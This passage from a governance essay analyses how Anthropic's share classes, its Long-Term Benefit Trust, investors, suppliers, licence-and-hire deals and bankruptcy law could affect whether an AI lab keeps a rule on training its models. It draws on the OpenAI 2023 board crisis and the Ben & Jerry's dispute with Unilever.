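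A company can also lose its public benefit status well before a sale, as xAI did. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 9, 2024. xAI combined with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026 in an all-share deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. xAI's public-benefit duties had ended almost two years before that acquisition. SpaceX went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

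A company can change its stated purpose without changing its legal status. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's 2021 charter referred to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions of the charter replaced this wording.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of common stock:

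| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
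| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct 50.1% of the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more Class A stock doesn't dilute the founders' vote, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1% (Libnanews, *Anthropic*).

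The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors but has no vote on general matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates this board majority to April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

Stockholders have always had some way to override the trust. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices, obtained an earlier version of the charter from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the two routes in that version for changing the trust's provisions. One was a three-part vote that included 50% of the Series A preferred stock, a class held by early investors, and 75% of the voting power of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85%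 of the company's general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. Holders of just over 15% of the counted votes could therefore block the second route, but not the first.

The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Whether stockholders should be able to override the trust is a separate question about funding.

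Anthropic's listing changed who can overrule its trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders do so if the employees support them, but his summary doesn't give the percentages. The binding terms are in the charter and the trust agreement, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists among the exhibits to the prospectus.

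If Mowshowitz's reading is right, an outside bidder can't gain the power to override the trust by buying shares on the market. Employees' votes would also be hard to collect, because employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, according to Rijo. But the example rule exists partly to restrain a lab's own executives, and Anthropic's founders include its chief executive and its president. If the founders and staff can together overrule the trust, it offers little protection against a change they both want.

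### What a hostile bidder could win

A bidder for every Class A share would have to buy the roughly 1.7 billion that the seven founders hold, some through stock options. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives each founder's holding. At the offering price of $83, the founders' shares would cost about $141 billion, and all of Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion.

The bidder would then have 49.9% of the vote on general matters, and the founders would have 50.1%, even though they would no longer own any Class A stock. The founders would elect three directors and the trust would elect the other four, so the bidder would elect none. The bidder couldn't force a merger either, because the board must approve a merger before stockholders can vote on it.

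Buying the business partners' shares wouldn't help an acquirer gain control. Class N stock generally converts to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, but Class A has 49.9% of the vote however many shares there are. Amazon's agreement also caps its stake at 12%, according to Rijo.

The bidder would do better if the founders disagreed. Seven founders who all vote yes or no can't tie, but six can, so a single departure or abstention makes a three-three split possible. The Class F share would then generally follow the Class A vote, provided there was a quorum. A bidder who held all the Class A stock would control the whole vote on general matters. Even one with 60% of the Class A votes cast would end up with 60% of the total, because the Class F share would split the same way:

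(0.60 × 49.9%) + (0.60 × 50.1%) = 60%

That could win the bidder three of the seven seats, but the trust's four directors could still refuse a merger. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic claims only, in its prospectus, that the structure could make an unwanted merger, a tender offer or the removal of directors more difficult.

### A merger the founders want

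A friendly merger is much easier. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a merger with OpenAI in November 2023. Under the new structure, he has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC.

The board votes on a merger first. If all seven directors attend, four votes are enough, so the trust's four directors can approve the merger or stop it. The trust can also replace those directors before they vote. If the board approves, the merger agreement goes to the stockholders. Delaware ordinarily requires a majority of the outstanding voting power, which Class F has by itself. Unless the charter sets a higher threshold, four directors and four founders could sell Anthropic over the objection of every other stockholder with a general vote.

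The trust's power to veto the merger as a class then depends on the wording that decided *Warner* and *Avatex*. If its consent right covers changes made "by merger", the trust can veto a merger that would cancel its share. If the charter mentions only amendments, it probably can't. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which announced the arrangement in 2023, said the trust would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the business. Notice gives the trustees time to replace directors but doesn't let them refuse the deal.

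If the trust's directors opposed the merger, the founders would have to override the trust first. That may be harder than it looks from the voting figures, because charter amendments have to start with the board, and a board majority elected by the trust could decline to propose its own removal. The override would bypass the board only if the drafters had written it into the Class T terms, so that a stockholder vote alone ended the trust's rights, or into the trust agreement, which isn't part of the charter.

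Stockholders who objected could sue over the balancing duty, but the lenient standard for directors makes it unlikely that they would win.

### When the founders leave

The founders' control doesn't pass to their heirs or to whoever buys their shares. As founders leave, their votes inside Founder LLC pass to the remaining founders, so if only three remained, two of them could presumably direct 50.1% of the vote. Once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, according to Libnanews' account of the final prospectus. When that period ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The whole process takes about 18 months.

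After that, the Class A holders decide general matters, including mergers, and elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The board is divided into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on KSL. If the three seats were spread evenly among the groups, a hostile bidder would need three annual elections to win them all.

The trust would still appoint the majority, so Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. He also describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They may be well qualified to judge a takeover bid, but they would probably need outside advice in a dispute over whether a training run had changed a model's goals.

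The drafters also planned for the trust losing its share. According to the KSL report, if someone not committed to Anthropic's mission acquired the share, directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions are much weaker than a trust's veto, because they let directors decide how to balance that purpose against other interests, and the new holder could choose those directors.

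### Ben & Jerry's inside Unilever

Anthropic's trust has never faced a takeover. The longest test of a mission board inside a larger company is at Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer-goods group Unilever bought in 2000 for $326 million. The merger agreement kept an independent board at Ben & Jerry's, and most of the board's members choose their own successors. The board has primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever took responsibility for finances and operations, and appointed the chief executive.

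Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, but it had agreed by contract to leave some decisions to a board it didn't control, and that board could try to enforce the agreement in court. Most sellers don't get terms this strong. The arrangement lasted two decades without a major lawsuit.

The first serious break between Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent board came over sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream there because doing so conflicted with its values. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who could keep selling in the territories. The board regarded the question as a matter of social mission, while Unilever regarded it as an operational decision. The example rule is open to the same kind of dispute over what counts as changing a model's goals.

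The board sued in New York and asked for an injunction. The judge refused in August 2022 because the board had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December. The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking statements in support of Palestinian refugees. It later accused Unilever of removing the chief executive without proper consultation. Unilever denied breaching the agreements.

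Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which it spun off in December 2025. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder of Ben & Jerry's, had resigned in September, saying that the independence promised in the merger agreement was gone. Magnum questioned whether Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, was fit to serve, which she disputed. New governance rules, including a nine-year limit on service, then made her and other long-serving directors ineligible. Magnum presented the rules as ordinary good governance, while critics saw an attempt to take over the board.

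At the start of 2026 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's still existed and its 2024 lawsuit continued. Its contract had survived two corporate owners, but the parent had changed who could sit on the board. A lab that wanted to keep a similar board through a sale would need to write fixed eligibility rules into the merger agreement and name someone outside the parent to decide disputes about them. Speed would matter more to a lab than it did to Ben & Jerry's, because a new owner could retrain a model long before a court ruled.

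### Licence-and-hire deals

A buyer may not need the company at all. In a licence-and-hire deal, it licenses the technology, hires the people who know how to develop it, and leaves the company in place. Four deals show the pattern, with the prices as news outlets reported them:

| Company and date | What moved | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff went to Microsoft, which also licensed the models, for about $650 million | The company, its models and a new chief executive |
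| Character.AI, August 2024 | Both founders and about 30 staff went to Google, which also licensed the technology, for about $2.7 billion | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | The chief executive and about 40 staff went to Google, which also licensed the technology, for $2.4 billion | The coding product, the brand and most of the staff, which Cognition bought days later |
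| Groq, December 2025 | The founder and other senior staff went to Nvidia, which also licensed the chip technology, for about $20 billion | The company, its cloud service and a new chief executive |

Inflection and Character.AI are closer comparisons for a lab that trains its own models than Groq, which designs chips, or Windsurf, which made a coding tool. Inflection is the closest because it was a public benefit corporation. When Microsoft hired its staff and licensed its models, Inflection kept its duty to balance the public interest, and Microsoft took on no such duty.

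These deals avoid most of the votes that a merger or a large asset sale would require. Hiring staff needs no stockholder vote. The licences were non-exclusive, so the company could keep using the technology or license it to others, and could argue that it had not sold substantially all of its assets. A court might disagree if nothing of value remained, but investors who have received a large payment have little reason to sue. A trust with a veto over charter amendments and mergers could not use it to block such a deal.

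Competition authorities have been more willing to treat these deals as acquisitions. In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how. It then cleared the deal on competition grounds, without considering whether Microsoft should keep any rules that Inflection had adopted.

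A charter can't follow the staff because it governs only the corporation, its directors and its stockholders. An engineer who resigns is no longer subject to the lab's policies, and California law voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law still prevent them from taking the weights or secret training methods, but the licence gives the new employer permission to use these. Anthropic's rule on Class E stock does little to deter employees from leaving for a competitor, since they lose a vote but no money.

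The best place to protect a training rule is therefore the licence. A lab's charter could require the trust's consent before the lab gives anyone a copy of the weights, but not before it lets customers use a model on its own servers. The trust could then insist that the licensee get two independent signatures before changing the model's goals and send its log to the outside auditor. If the licensee ignored those conditions, the lab could end the licence and sue. The trust would need its own right to enforce the conditions so that new management could not waive them.

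The trust would have to bargain while the staff were threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when Microsoft offered to hire them. If the trust refused the licence, the engineers could still leave and build a new model with the buyer's computing power. That would take time and a lot of the buyer's money, but the old lab's training rule would not apply to the new model.

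## Investors' power over funding

An investor can influence how a lab trains its models without buying the lab or holding votes in it, if the investor can withhold something the lab needs, usually money or computing power. Votes let a shareholder choose directors or approve a merger. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, so they can't elect directors who would repeal the example rule, but they could ask for its repeal as a condition of their next investment.

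### How funding carries conditions

Investors often commit a large sum but pay it in stages, and each payment can depend on the lab meeting a target. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who notes that venture capital funds can use staged payments to press a lab to give safety a lower priority. An investor with discretion over the next payment can raise training in conversation, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

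Private investors usually buy preferred shares, which rank ahead of common stock if the company is sold or wound up and often carry veto rights. Anthropic's investors had a version of these rights before its listing. According to Fried and Reiter, certain board decisions, listed in a private agreement, could require the approval of either a director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of all the directors. The trust chose four of the seven directors, or 57%, so its directors could block those decisions but couldn't approve them alone. A veto can't force a lab to drop a rule, but an investor can use it as leverage, for example by consenting to a new funding round only if the lab drops the rule.

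Lenders use covenants, which are promises the borrower makes in a loan agreement, such as to keep a minimum amount of cash. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually stop lending and demand early repayment, or waive the breach in return for payment. Labs are borrowing more from banks. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Anthropic was seeking a credit line of more than $10 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

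A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares when an agreed event happens. Until then the holder is a creditor, so the company may have to repay the money if the event doesn't happen. OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 reportedly gave investors this kind of right to repayment if the company failed to restructure within two years. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

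Amazon also supplies Anthropic's computing power and has agreed to lend it money. Cape Fear Advisors describe a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing capacity. If Amazon delivers late, Anthropic could have less computing power and less credit at the same time.

Investors can also put pressure on the board through employees. Staff at a private lab often hold valuable shares that they can't easily sell, so the company arranges for an investor to buy some of those shares. If the investor pulls out because of something the board did, the staff lose money and may turn against the board. After a listing, staff can sell on the market once any restrictions end, but a fall in the share price reduces the value of their pay.

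### A simple bargaining model

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a month more than it earns. A funder offers enough money to keep it going for years, but only if it drops the example rule. The lab can refuse and look for a rival funder who will accept the rule. Suppose that running out of cash would destroy $50 billion of value, and that each month the lab has the same chance, *p*, of signing a rival. With *n* months of cash, the expected cost of refusing is:

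(1 − *p*)^*n* × $50 billion

| Chance of signing a rival each month | Expected cost with 3 months' cash | Expected cost with 18 months' cash |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $43 billion | $20 billion |
| 15% | $31 billion | $3 billion |
| 40% | $11 billion | Almost nothing |

If the directors and the trust would accept an expected loss of up to $15 billion to keep the rule, the lab can keep it with three months' cash only when rival funders are plentiful. With eighteen months' cash, it can keep the rule unless rival funders are scarce.

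The lab can also make its cash last longer by spending less. At a 15% monthly chance of finding a rival, halving its losses would make three months' cash last six and cut the expected cost of refusing to $19 billion, which is still too much. The lab would have to reduce its losses to a third of their current level, which would make the cash last nine months and lower the expected cost to about $12 billion. A lab that has signed fixed contracts for computing power may be unable to cut that much.

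Delay in funding negotiations helps the funder because the lab uses up its cash in the meantime. A lab that starts with eighteen months' cash and negotiates for fifteen months has three months' cash left and a weaker position, so it should raise money well before it needs to.

The model probably understates the danger because it treats each month as independent of the others. When a large funder withdraws, others may wonder what it knows, and a market crash can cause them all to withdraw at once. Rival funders may also dislike the rule for the same reasons.

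The funder may, however, be bluffing. A shareholder with $20 billion already in the lab would lose much of it if the lab failed, so it might provide the money even if the lab kept the rule.

Requiring a trust's consent can strengthen the directors' position, because they can truthfully tell the funder that they can't drop the rule on their own. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about negotiators who give up their own power to concede. The funder then has to persuade the trustees, who have no shares to lose. But the trustees care about the lab's mission, and a lab without money can't pursue it, so a threat to withhold funding may work on them too.

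### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had accepted unusually weak rights. A nonprofit board controlled the for-profit company they had invested in, and OpenAI had told them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held a 49% stake, according to Fried and Reiter, but it had no seat on the board.

On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to press reports, directors also worried that he was commercialising products too quickly. Greg Brockman, the board's chair and a co-founder of OpenAI, resigned in protest.

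Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the announcement. It publicly expressed confidence in OpenAI's new leadership but privately pressed for his return. Other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

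Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

The board held out over the weekend. On Sunday it appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

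On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Its signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive.

On November 22, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. The share sale went ahead early the next year.

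No investor had used a vote to achieve this. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so its offer to hire OpenAI's staff effectively threatened a licence-and-hire deal. OpenAI could have lost its staff within days, however much cash it had, and another funder couldn't have replaced them.

It is hard to say how much the employees' shares influenced them, because many were also loyal to Altman and the board had given them little explanation for firing him. The board was also defending its judgment of Altman, while the example rule would give staff a written standard to support. A board that refused to break such a rule might have kept more of its staff, though the pending share sale would still have given them a reason to want a quick settlement.

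### SoftBank's condition

In March 2025, before OpenAI's next major restructuring, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for the company. OpenAI would receive $10 billion at first and the other $30 billion by the end of the year. Under the written terms, the second payment could fall by $20 billion, to $10 billion, if OpenAI hadn't restructured by December 31.

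At the time, OpenAI's for-profit arm capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank's condition was that this company be replaced by a corporation with no cap.

OpenAI had already proposed a bigger change in December 2024, under which the nonprofit would have kept a large shareholding but lost control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose approval it needed, OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control. The revised restructuring, completed in October, removed the cap and left the nonprofit in control. SoftBank paid the rest of its money in December.

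The attorneys general could resist the change because they didn't depend on SoftBank's money. Trustees who need the lab to survive are less free to resist. SoftBank may not have given anything up, because it may have cared only about the cap. The restructuring didn't repeal a rule about training, but it shows that an investor can get a lab's basic documents rewritten by making a payment conditional on it.

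### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic has also changed its position on funding when it needed money. Dario Amodei had worried publicly about taking money from authoritarian countries. In a 2025 memo, he told employees that the company needed capital from the Middle East, and that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that September.

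Anthropic now needs outside money much less than it did. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each in November. That sale raised about $79 billion, and a private sale to business partners added $26 billion. Together with the September holdings, this comes to about $237 billion, before fees and any spending since September. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million.

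But Anthropic also has large spending commitments. Estimates in October put those for computing at roughly $800 billion. By November 10, its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, totaled $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that Anthropic could owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts.

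If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $17 billion a quarter, it would total about $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. Over the same period Anthropic must pay about $447.5 billion under its contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Other costs at recent levels would add $60 billion to $90 billion, depending on whether one counts non-cash items such as pay in shares. By this rough calculation, the shortfall would be $220 billion to $250 billion, about as much money as Anthropic has.

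This assumption is pessimistic, because revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone. Still, Anthropic would have trouble cutting its spending if revenue disappointed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an earlier estimate of $518 billion in spending, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay even if it did not use the capacity. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may need more financing "sooner than expected".

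### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon and Google each own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Anthropic has also agreed to buy about $110 billion of cloud computing from each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Anthropic said in a draft of its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed, which they can do without a vote at Anthropic.

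CNN Chile reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and that this was a main reason for its operating loss. If a supplier refused to provide more capacity unless Anthropic dropped the example rule, Anthropic could expect to pay similarly high prices to get capacity elsewhere at short notice.

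Anthropic does have alternatives, because it uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and can move work between them. It also rents computing power from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts that bill at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity.

Threatening Anthropic would also be risky for its suppliers. Amazon and Google would hurt a customer that owes them large sums and in which they own valuable stakes. A supplier that withheld capacity it had already sold could also face a claim for breach of contract, so the suppliers have the most leverage when Anthropic wants new capacity or has to renew a contract.

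### What public shareholders can do

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders or its trust, but they can push the share price down by selling. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that value, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling new shares equal to about 4% of the company. If the price halved, it would have to sell about 7% to raise the same amount.

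A fall of that size would not be unusual. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites the bank Truist's study of 32 of the largest share offerings ever, which found that more than half of the stocks lost at least 50% at some point in their first year. Anthropic could still afford to raise money after such a fall, but employees would feel the loss in their shares.

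Investors knew that Anthropic might put its mission ahead of profit. In its prospectus, Anthropic reminds them of its duty to balance the two, and Hindustan Times quotes it as promising a "different approach from that of a typical company". *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns.

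These warnings should make it harder for shareholders to claim that Anthropic misled them if it later gives up revenue to keep a safeguard, but they don't oblige it to give up that revenue. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that the company won't slow its AI development unless the rest of the industry does.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors could value the stock less because of Anthropic's public benefit status. Any such discount did not stop Anthropic from selling its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78. Investors had lowered their valuations in the weeks before the sale, but they did so after a briefing on the company's finances and a sharp fall in technology stocks.

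### Should investors be able to overrule a mission body?

Trustees and nonprofit directors are usually criticized for giving way to investors. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they also worry that "guardians", their term for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission, may do too much. They argue that this is a risk because investors can't remove guardians and nothing rewards guardians for achieving the mission. Guardians who do too much can harm both the company and their own cause. In Fried and Reiter's view, a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors end the guardians' power can reduce this risk for investors, and they expect future companies with guardians to adopt one. They say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors can't remove.

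Their main evidence comes from Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. When the Ben & Jerry's board tried to end sales in the Palestinian territories, Unilever responded by giving the local licensee permanent rights to sell there. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months, according to Gioino. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while most of the directors who had dismissed him and several safety-minded researchers left.

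Fried and Reiter also consider companies where a mission body has coexisted peacefully with outside investors. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Both bodies depend on the company's profits to fund their charitable work, so they mostly want what investors want. Patagonia and Bosch have mission bodies but no outside investors to overrule. Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only three cases Fried and Reiter know of where the structure creates a sharp conflict between the mission body and outside investors.

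Three cases can't establish much, and the two failures can be interpreted in other ways. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 after its failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business, so the dispute can't explain the whole loss. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would be safer if its board had held out. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

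*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws a different lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It blames a structure that left the parent's power over the company's mission unchecked, and argues that a parent should owe fiduciary-like duties to a benefit corporation it wholly owns. Later events give this view some support. Fried and Reiter recount that the remaining independent directors resigned in January 2026 rather than sign the new parent's code of conduct, leaving only the parent's two appointees on the board. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

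In both cases, the guardians lost to people who had no formal power to overrule them. This supports the argument for a kill switch in one respect, because a vote with a known threshold would be more orderly than 700 people threatening to resign.

The objection to a kill switch is that it defeats the purpose of having guardians. Investors have little reason to remove trustees who cost them nothing, so they would use it when a safeguard became expensive. Fried and Reiter concede that the kill switch substantially weakens guardians' ability to protect society and makes them more likely to do too little. Fried told Gioino that he expects Anthropic's guardians to back down if investors strongly object to their plans. Trustees applying the example rule would have the same reason to consent to its repeal rather than be voted out.

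A high threshold would stop one funder from removing the trustees alone. It would help less if the lab were nearly out of cash, because most of the investors might then agree that the rule had to be dropped.

A lab could instead give its guardians less power. The boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did damage with broad decisions, the first by withdrawing a product from a market and the second by dismissing a chief executive. The trust in the example rule can only refuse to change that rule. The lab might lose an investment if the trust refuses, but a lab with eighteen months' cash could probably survive that. The case for a kill switch is therefore weaker for this trust, unless the lab is so short of money that one refusal could close it.

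When Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, Anthropic's investors held the kill switch. If Mowshowitz has read the new terms correctly, the founders and employees now hold it together. But employees own shares, and according to a *Harvard Law Review* article that Fried and Reiter cite, staff paid in equity will care more about profit than the mission. Public shareholders who disliked a costly training rule could sell their shares, which would lower the price and give employees a reason to vote against the trust.

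## Insolvency: who takes control and what a sale removes

A lab is insolvent when it can't pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than its assets are worth. No frontier AI lab has gone through bankruptcy. Anthropic has enough cash that it is unlikely to fail soon, although its computing commitments run for years. No court has decided what happens to a lab's training rules in bankruptcy, so any prediction has to rest on general bankruptcy law.

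### Who runs a bankrupt company

US companies go bankrupt under the federal Bankruptcy Code, usually under Chapter 7 or Chapter 11. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, the company normally stops trading, and a trustee takes over, sells what it owns and divides the money among its creditors. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, the company keeps operating while it works out a plan for its debts, and its existing managers usually stay in charge as the "debtor in possession", with most of a trustee's powers and duties. Many Chapter 11 cases end in a sale of the whole business, so a model can change hands under either chapter.

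The filing creates an estate, which holds nearly everything the company owned at that moment, including any model weights. It also starts an automatic stay, which stops most creditors from suing the company or seizing its property. Secured lenders are paid first from the assets that back their loans. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, then a few debts with legal priority, such as some wages and taxes, and then the ordinary unsecured creditors. Shareholders receive whatever remains, which is usually nothing.

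Whoever runs the estate must get as much value as possible for the people with claims on it. When there is too little money to pay the creditors in full, those people are mostly the creditors. No court appears to have decided how a public benefit corporation's duty to balance other interests applies in that situation.

A trust that elects most of a lab's directors doesn't automatically lose that power when the lab files for Chapter 11. In a 1986 case about the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville, a federal appeals court said that shareholders could normally keep electing directors during a reorganisation unless they clearly abused the right. It added that a judge might stop them if the company was insolvent, because they would no longer have a real stake in it. In Chapter 7 a trustee takes over from the directors, and a judge can also appoint a trustee in Chapter 11 for fraud or gross mismanagement.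 The trust could still elect directors after a trustee took over, but they would have almost no control over the lab.

Lenders and suppliers may have more influence than the board. A bankrupt lab needs to borrow immediately to keep its models running. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues note in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that companies often seek such loans, secured by substantially all of their assets. The new lender can make the loan conditional on a sale by a fixed date. If Anthropic failed and cancelled its long-term computing contracts, Amazon and Google, which both compete with it, could be among its largest creditors. They could end up owning the lab, because a bankruptcy plan can give creditors shares instead of money.

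### Who can stop a filing

A trust that expected to lose its rule in bankruptcy might want the power to veto a filing. Federal courts won't enforce a company's contractual promise not to file, because strong lenders would demand that promise from every borrower. But state law decides who can authorise a filing, so lenders and investors write vetoes into charters and operating agreements instead. A share that carries such a veto is often called a golden share, and courts disagree about when to enforce the veto.

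In *Intervention Energy* (2016), a lender agreed to waive a company's defaults if the company raised $30 million by a deadline. According to Weil Restructuring's *All That Glitters*, the company also had to sell the lender one ownership unit for $1 and require every unit holder's approval for a bankruptcy filing. As the deadline approached, the holders of the other 22,000,000 units approved a filing, and the lender objected. The Delaware bankruptcy court held that the lender's veto was void because it violated federal public policy. The lender was mainly a creditor, owed no duty to anyone but itself, and had obtained the veto only to control whether the company could file.

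A real investor, by contrast, kept its veto over a bankruptcy filing in *Franchise Services* (2018). An investment bank's subsidiary had put $15 million into a car-rental company in return for preferred stock that could convert into 49.76% of the company's common stock. The charter required the preferred stockholders' approval for a filing, but in 2017 the company filed without asking for it. The bank also said the company owed it a fee, so the company argued that the veto really belonged to a creditor. According to Jones Day's *Fifth Circuit Rules That Corporate Charter Provision Requiring Shareholder Consent* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that a genuine shareholder doesn't lose its vote just because the company owes it money. The court declined to rule on golden shares in general, but suggested that a veto might not hold up if it belonged to a creditor with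 no stake in the company, or to one that took shares as a ruse to secure its debt.

A mission trust's share resembles both. Like the lender in *Intervention Energy*, the trust would hold a single share, would probably have paid almost nothing for it, and would have no stake in the company's profits. But it wouldn't be trying to collect a debt, and its share would have other uses, such as electing directors. Weil Restructuring says it is unclear how much equity a creditor must hold to count as a genuine owner. That test is hard to apply to a trust, which is neither a creditor nor an owner with an economic stake.

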